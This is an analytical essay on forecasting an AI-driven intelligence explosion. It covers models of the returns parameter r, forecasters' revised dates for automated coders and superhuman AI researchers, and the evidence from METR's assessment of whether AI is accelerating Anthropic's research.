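Uncertainty about *r* matters more than luck does. To illustrate this, Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the wide range that Ho and Whitfill gave for computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09. They then used the smooth version of the model, which leaves out luck, to calculate the time to reach infinity for each possible *r*.

This distribution gives a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median time to infinity is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The median matches the time for nine doublings only by coincidence.

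Including the cases in which *r* is 1 or less, the model reaches infinity within 17 months with a probability of about 37%, within five years with 63%, and within ten years with 69%. In most of the remaining cases, it never does. The probability rises little after the first few years, as in the example of the loop that might not exist.

The average wait is infinite, even if we count only the cases in which *r* is above 1 and infinity is certain to arrive. In the smooth model, the wait in months is about

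6.5 ÷ (λ − β)

With Chan and colleagues' difference of 0.39, this gives nearly 17 months. A difference of 0.039 gives almost 14 years, and 0.0039 gives about 139 years. Each time the difference shrinks by a factor of ten, the wait becomes ten times longer. Among very small differences, a range ten times closer to zero is also about ten times narrower, so the difference is about ten times less likely to fall within it. The longer wait and the lower probability cancel out, so every such range adds the same amount to the average. There are infinitely many of these ranges, so the average is infinite.

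Anyone who reports an "expected date" for a singularity therefore has to say whether it is a median or an average, because the average may be infinite. An infinite average doesn't mean that powerful AI would take long to arrive. The extremely long waits come from values of *r* barely above 1, for which software still improves about as fast as it would at a constant pace.

Li and colleagues stress that none of these numbers is a forecast. They start from a fully automated loop, leave out limits from compute and data, and use a distribution for *r* that the calculation does not confirm. The point at which *A* becomes infinite is also not a threshold for superintelligence. The model is useful for showing what kind of uncertainty to expect, but a dated forecast also needs estimates of when AI will fully automate its own research and how much improvement superintelligence requires.

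### Odds that start from full automation

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimated a 60% chance that, after full automation, software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. They gave a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. The chances of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%.

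They calculated these odds by running a simple model many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible. The starting AI can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold at once. They assumed this increase makes software progress between two and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of eight. The other main inputs were their estimates of *r* and of the distance to the ceiling.

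The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. In one survey, five researchers estimated how much faster overall AI progress would be, and their answers ranged from two to 20 times. They gave higher figures when they estimated the contribution of each source of speed-up separately.

The initial jump explains much of the 60%. Forethought assumes that software has recently produced half of AI progress and more compute the other half, so three years of overall progress correspond to six years of software progress. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, one year would bring four years of overall progress. The chance that *r* is above 1 also happens to be about 60% in this model, but the two probabilities are distinct, because a loop that is slowing down can still pass the three-year mark if it starts fast enough, and an accelerating loop can miss it.

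Ten years of progress in one year is less likely because it needs both a distant ceiling and returns that stay high for a long time. Davidson and Houlden thought 30 years of progress in one year would not happen without a fundamentally different approach to AI. They wrote that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted" and gave more weight to the general picture, that progress could easily be three times as fast as before, and possibly ten times.

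These odds also apply only if nobody pauses for safety or legal reasons, and they aren't tied to a calendar date. Getting the odds for a given date means combining them with a forecast of when full automation will arrive. For example, someone who gives full automation a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and thinks the speedup is equally likely whenever automation arrives, should give a 30% chance that automation arrives by then and compresses three years of progress into the following year.

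### How one group's dates moved

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasters have published dates for several milestones and moved them both earlier and later. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is close to superintelligence, though the AI need not be far better than those experts.

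The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was automated. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates closer again. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, by which he thought one was as likely as not to exist, went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

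Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked the original scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's path from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside any speed-up from AI, they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further.

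In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what time horizon would amount to an automated coder, so they added a method based on revenue and another based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. This last method extrapolates the speed-up minus one, because a factor of 1 means no speed-up. Going from 1.5 to 2 times as fast therefore counts as one doubling. All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project considered a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust.

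Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all considered a superhuman AI researcher likely to arrive in 2027, provided nobody substantially and deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress among them, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

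Those odds correspond to an average hazard of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 a year from the date of the update to the end of 2027. The rising hazard in the earlier table doesn't reach 0.4 until its ninth year.

The forecasters made this change mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The new evidence concerned the same assumption that had led them to push their dates back in December 2025, which was how much AI helps with research before it can do all of it.

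They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's share of automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much more each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to AI's speed-up of research | July or December 2027 |
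| A toy model by Davidson that assumes a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods don't need a shortening loop. Lifland and colleagues point out that if progress continued at its recent pace, with no further acceleration from automation, a superhuman AI researcher would still probably arrive by the end of 2027. The full model gives an earlier date partly because it includes this acceleration, but also because it usually starts with better research judgement. When the group also required the model's runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later because those runs grew more slowly.

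The agreement between the methods is less reassuring because most of them rely on information from one company over a short period, so a mistake in that information would affect them together. The three methods used in August had also agreed, yet the forecast changed a great deal within three months. The full model's result is particularly fragile, because a model that gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance may be wrong, and keeping only its few matching runs doesn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusions, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

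### Forecasters who expect slower progress

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier in November, though not always by as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The same article reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

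Mowshowitz thinks everyone should give superintelligence in 2027 a meaningful chance, but worries that some people now treat it as the default. He also argues that many forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since AI companies had already described how fast their research was going. If so, part of November's sudden jump in forecasts corrected old mistakes, and the jump does not show that the hazard rate rose equally suddenly. He also warns that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can shift the dates a lot, so plans should allow for superintelligence arriving either in 2027 or later.

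Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before the November evidence, gave a much lower estimate of about 6% for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. This doesn't directly contradict a high chance by the end of 2027, because a rising hazard can put most of the probability in the later months. But anyone who accepts both numbers must believe either that the hazard rises very steeply during 2027 or that the November evidence justified a large change in the estimate.

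Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) is the most detailed reply to the AI Futures Project. Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but came to doubt that AI caused most of the speed-up. A more basic objection holds even if AI did cause most of it. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but people who expect superintelligence late often doubt the next step, from AI that is superhuman at research to AI that surpasses experts at everything. That step might depend on data from other fields, which is slow to collect.

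The chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 is the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by then, multiplied by the chance that the remaining step also finishes in time. If both are 50%, the result is 25%. If the first rises to 80% and the second stays at 50%, the result is 40%. A result of 65%, the highest figure in the November update, requires the second chance to be at least 65%, even if a superhuman AI researcher is certain. That researcher might not arrive until the second half of 2027, which would leave only a few months for the remaining step.

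Tadepalli is unsure how large the obstacle in other fields is, but argues that METR's report gives no reason to think it smaller than before. This seems right. Evidence that rounds of AI research are getting shorter should raise the odds of a superhuman AI researcher, but someone who expected progress to stall outside AI research can accept it and still expect superintelligence to arrive late. Tadepalli also finds people's reactions suspiciously one-sided. Forecasters who respond to evidence in both directions should sometimes move their dates later, as the AI Futures Project did in 2025.

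Past forecasts give sceptics only limited support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting political events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. When these leaders predicted an event within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

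Like the company leaders, *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. It assumed the strongest loop of the scenarios, and real progress was about two thirds to three quarters as fast as it predicted. Most forecasters outside the companies underestimated the pace. Neither record covers the step that Tadepalli questions, because no AI has yet taken it.

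## Whether AI progress is speeding up because of AI

The forecasts that changed in November 2026 relied mostly on measurements from inside one company. Those measurements show an improvement loop that keeps accelerating only if AI progress is faster than it used to be, AI's help caused the speedup, and each better system adds more speed than the one before it.

A company can speed up AI progress by buying more chips as well as by using AI, and AI's help can raise the pace once without raising it any further. Benchmark scores and time horizons can show that progress is faster, but finding the cause takes information from inside the companies. There is very little evidence of any kind on whether AI's help is growing fast enough to keep progress accelerating.

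### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published their findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

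METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

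"Twice as fast" also assumes that a one-point gain on the index represents the same improvement in ability at every level. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

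Outsiders can't check this attribution. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, so readers can trust that they are its real view. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might have reached a different view.

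Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. Its published August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

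METR's main estimate compares the average pace in two periods, so it doesn't show whether the pace was still rising at the end. An average of 1.9 over a year could mean that progress jumped to 1.9 times its old pace in October 2025 and stayed there, or that the pace climbed evenly from 1 to 2.8 times the old one. In the first case, AI's contribution may have levelled off. In the second, it was still growing quickly at the end of the year.

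A single unusually good model can also make the pace of progress seem to have risen. Suppose an index normally rises by ten points a year, and one model adds an extra ten. Progress doubles that year, but the next year brings ten points again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and an unchanged pace otherwise. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's more recent internal models rule it out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, but that increase comes from better data about the same period and does not show that the pace rose.

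### Longer tasks

METR's other main evidence comes from tests whose results anyone can compare across companies. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explained that the horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and that the AI is usually much faster than the person. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI works alone for 27 hours.

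At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold before 2024, when they doubled about every seven months. Progress on this measure has clearly sped up, but most of the change came well before the period that METR studied at Anthropic. A forum post about an earlier 2026 version of the test, *METR Time Horizons*, already put the growth at about tenfold a year. The record therefore looks more like one change from a slower exponential trend to a faster one than like a doubling time that keeps falling.

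Measurement error could hide a small further fall in the doubling time. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, which is three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the current pace. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate, because METR tests every model on the same tasks and many of the errors affect all models alike. But only a large change in the doubling time would stand out.

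Time horizons can also grow without limit while the underlying improvement is modest. If an AI has a fixed chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work, a 27-hour horizon corresponds to a failure rate of about 2.5% an hour. Each halving of that rate doubles the horizon, first to 54 hours and then to 108. At a rate of zero the horizon would be infinite, but Ord's caution about the time between mistakes would still apply, and the AI could be worse than people at other kinds of task.

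METR's update found this unevenness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks need judgement that a program can't check, and designing good evaluations is part of AI research.

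### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Companies have better information than outsiders about what AI contributes, but the numbers they publish mostly measure activity. The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents rose 100-fold, which shows how much it uses the agents but doesn't measure how much sooner its next model will be ready. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. It said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

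METR's Thomas Kwa worked out what eight times the code might mean for research, in a July note that gives a personal view. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, research output depends on code and other work with equal weight, so a researcher's speed-up is

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This result depends very little on how easily code can replace other research work, such as reading and thinking. The table shows Kwa's results for different values of σ, which here measures how easily researchers can substitute one for the other.

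| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers move their time away from coding. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding far more productive, which also frees a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the eightfold increase. The overall speed-up in research is therefore almost the same in both cases.

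The quality of the code matters more. In a METR trial from early 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though this estimate comes from only ten people. If the same is true at Anthropic, the increase in code is about 4.4-fold after correcting for the extra lines. Kwa also accounts for AI probably helping less with the most important code, and estimates a speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 times.

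Some of the new code may also be barely worth writing. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors a thousandfold. An engineer estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. Counting it as four years of saved labour would therefore greatly exaggerate its value to research.

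After considering these problems, Kwa's best guess was that coding agents made researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Research speeds up by less than that, because experiments need compute as well as people. A common rule of thumb, from Ryan Greenblatt, gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Research would then be 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7, times as fast, compared with an eightfold increase in code.

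Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt argues that if the median answer were literally true, Anthropic would value having AI as much as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely.

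There is good reason to distrust such answers. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer. That trial used much weaker AI, and the participants had little experience with it. METR later tried to repeat it, but found in a February update that the results had become unreliable, partly because of changes in who took part and the difficulty of timing programmers who ran several agents at once (METR, 2026). METR believed that AI was by then speeding programmers up more than before, though its data were only very weak evidence of how much. It also criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May, finding that the results provided little information about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed (METR, 2026).

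### More compute and new ways of training

Even where progress is clearly faster, AI's help is only one possible reason. Epoch AI tested whether four measures of AI capability had accelerated by fitting different curves to past data and checking which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons. But the acceleration appears to have come from reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through problems at length before answering. People could have invented these models without any help from AI, and one such invention doesn't make the next one come sooner.

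Reasoning models also led companies to rapidly increase spending on reinforcement learning, and *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth to this spending. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of all compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold just by moving compute from elsewhere. After that, the amount can only grow as fast as the total. METR's results had not shown the slowdown by November 2026, which counts somewhat against the explanation, but the predicted period was not over.

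Growth in research compute is an alternative explanation that is harder to separate from AI's help, because that help may have caused it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute to test ideas. In late November, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed out that faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute.

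Suppose AI triples the work that researchers do, and the company triples their compute for experiments as well. With Greenblatt's weights, software progress becomes

3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3 times as fast

With the extra labour alone, progress would have become 3^0.55, or 1.83, times as fast. AI's direct help therefore accounts for 0.83 of the total increase of 2, or about 42%. Tadepalli similarly calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%, compared with METR's figure of 80%. At that lower share, AI alone would have made overall progress less than 1.45 times as fast.

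Whether the extra compute should count as an effect of AI is debatable. If the company bought it only because AI had made researchers faster, AI caused the whole increase. But a company can triple its compute for experiments only once by taking it from other uses, and after that it needs new chips. Tadepalli's smaller share is the relevant one for an explosion that comes from software alone. METR can't settle how much research compute grew, at least in public. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

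Total growth can accelerate even when no individual company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noticed that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady three to four times a year, and Anthropic at about ten times. The total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

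Suppose two companies have revenues of 90 and 10, and the larger grows 3.5-fold every year while the smaller grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The acceleration ends when the faster-growing company makes up almost all of the total. The same can happen in an index that combines many tests or developers, so a rising growth rate in a combined measure does not prove that any of its components is accelerating.

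### Whether AI's help is growing fast enough

If AI did double the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a factor of four to nine. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. AI improves through better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half of progress, and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling software progress takes 3², or nine, times the labour. The range allows for uncertainty about how much faster software has to improve.

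Cotra adds that a fixed amount of help from AI can't keep progress at a faster pace for long, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. In the idea production function, research labour has to grow twice as fast to sustain twice the growth rate of software quality. Tadepalli estimated that research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. To hold a doubled pace, total research labour would have to grow by a factor of 2.4², or almost six, each year. Staff growth provides a factor of 2.4, so AI's contribution would have to multiply the total by another 2.4 each year to keep progress from slowing again.

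For this reason, Cotra thinks AI may currently be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of around ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, though, the speed-up could be much smaller. With Greenblatt's weights, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if compute for experiments stays the same, but only three times the labour if that compute also triples.

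Several figures suggest that AI's help grew during the year. Kwa notes that Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the next quarter. In Kwa's simplest model, researchers were 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8 times as fast in those periods. Staff estimates of AI's help rose from a factor of about four in March to about 12 by November. These estimates could be far too high and still correctly show that AI's help had tripled, if people always exaggerate by the same factor. But the March figure comes from a poll and the later one from informal reports, so the two may not be comparable.

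The loop can accelerate only if AI's help with research grows. For it to accelerate without additional people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, that help has to grow enough. In the terms used earlier, *s* × *r* has to be above 1, where *s* is the number of times research labour doubles for each doubling of software quality.

The evidence is far from settling this, as a rough example shows. Suppose software quality doubled three times over the past year, and that a year ago AI contributed almost nothing to research. If AI now multiplies research labour by ten, labour has doubled about 3.3 times because of AI. That makes *s* about 1.1, so progress would accelerate if *r* were above 0.9. If AI multiplies labour only by three, *s* is about 0.53, and *r* would have to be above 1.9. Most of the central estimates of *r* lie between these two values. Whether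 the loop has crossed the threshold therefore depends on whether AI multiplies research labour at Anthropic by three or by ten, and nobody outside the company can measure that.

Two people who worked on the economics paper were equally cautious in a July note for METR (2026). They described their estimates of the strength of each link in the loop as very loose and a first draft. They were least sure how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable. They discussed several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, such as shortages of data or compute, or AI that gets better at research without getting better at much else. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

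METR's November assessment is some evidence for acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. The details of the bottlenecks METR considered are redacted.

### Research judgement and improving the improver

AI could speed up much of research and still leave the most important decisions to people. Anthropic's results are strongest when the AI is given a goal. On its standard test of speeding up the training of a small model, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found in October that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most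 important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. Its staff picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Suggestions from the best model of November 2025 were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview in April 2026 were judged better 64% of the time. Since Anthropic chose moments when people had made poor choices, a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between the models is more informative, though a Claude model acted as the judge.

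In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Having a score also makes this problem much more like the training-code test than most research is.

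The "shadow evaluations" of 2026 removed this advantage. AI systems wrote papers on questions that human researchers had already worked on, and those researchers judged the papers and rejected them. These researchers know better than anyone which difficulties a good answer has to deal with, although they may be hard to please when a paper takes a different approach from their own. Together with METR's failure to get a useful evaluation from any model, the rejections suggest that AI was much better at carrying out research than at deciding what was worth finding out. This doesn't rule out a loop, since Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and that people could steer far more work than before. But the loop would then depend on how much work one person can steer.

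The evidence from public discoveries is also mixed. In August, METR's *Q* (2026) collected data on how quickly people and AI were making discoveries in several fields. The discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, and that of mathematical results somewhat. Optimisations, such as faster algorithms, showed no dramatic acceleration, though they are the closest of the three to the improvements that a software loop needs. METR warned that AI companies may be making discoveries that they don't disclose, and companies have the most reason to keep their most valuable optimisations secret.

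An AI that has been improved may not be better at making improvements. Weco's AIDE2 showed that a system can improve an AI agent, but it did not show that the improved agent was better at making improvements. Suppose an agent scores 50 on a set of tasks and rewrites its own software until it scores 60. To test whether the loop is getting stronger, both versions would have to improve the same original agent with the same time and compute. If the old version again raises the score to 60 and the new one raises it to 65, the new version is a better improver. If both stop at 60, the agent has got better at the tasks but not at improving agents.

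This comparison takes little compute with small agents, and companies could run a similar one with their main models by giving successive models the same old version of the training code, the same compute and the same number of days, then measuring the gain. Anthropic's training-code test is close to this experiment, and Claude's results on it improved more than 17-fold in 11 months, but the test covers only one narrow part of the loop.

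### How long an accelerating loop looks steady

Better access to the companies would help identify causes, but a loop will still have completed only a few rounds when people most want to know whether it is accelerating. Li and colleagues calculated how long detection takes in an idealised case, using their model in which improvements arrive at random times. If each improvement doubles software quality, an observer needs about nine of them to tell acceleration from steady growth. By then, only about 9% of the expected time is left before the model reaches infinity. In the series that takes 19 months on average, that is less than two months.

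Telling the two cases apart takes this long because their early waits are so similar. In the accelerating case, the second wait is on average 24% shorter than the first, but random waits often differ by much more than that. We can calculate how strongly the data from a typical run favour acceleration, for an observer who knows the starting pace and considers only these two cases.

| Doublings observed | Typical odds in favour of acceleration |
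|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 6 | 4 to 1 |
| 9 | 98 to 1 |

Software progress at the earlier pace of one doubling every 4.5 months would have produced about three doublings between October 2025 and November 2026, and twice that pace would have produced about six. The loop was not fully automated for that whole period. Even if it had been, the timing of the doublings would typically have given odds of only between 1.2 to 1 and 4 to 1 in favour of acceleration.

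Real observers are worse off in most respects. They don't know the starting pace, they can't count the doublings exactly, and they have to consider more than two explanations. A partly automated loop would also accelerate more gently than this one, so the acceleration would take longer to detect. But if progress consists of many small improvements, good and bad luck average out within each doubling, and observers can detect acceleration sooner. Evidence about causes can also help. For example, an observer who can measure how much each new model speeds up researchers doesn't have to wait for the effect to show up in the overall pace.

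Fitting a curve to a much longer record has a different problem, which is that even a long trend may not continue. Von Foerster's 1960 population curve was fitted to two thousand years of data and reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but the world had a little over eight billion people on that day.

The curve has the population very nearly double each time the remaining time halves. From about three billion people in 1960, with 67 years to go, the population should have reached six billion in 1993 and 12 billion in 2010. The real population in 1993 was about 5.6 billion, only 7% below the curve, so a plot of the two would have shown an excellent fit 33 years after the prediction. But the population was growing by about 1.5% a year by then, and the curve required about 3%. By 2010 the world had seven billion people instead of 12 billion.

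A total can therefore stay close to an accelerating curve long after its growth has stopped accelerating. Even if an accelerating curve fits AI benchmark scores or time horizons well, that is little evidence that the loop is still getting stronger. The growth rate shows a change sooner, but it is harder to measure. A year of data on Anthropic narrowed it only to between 1.1 and 2.9 times its previous value.
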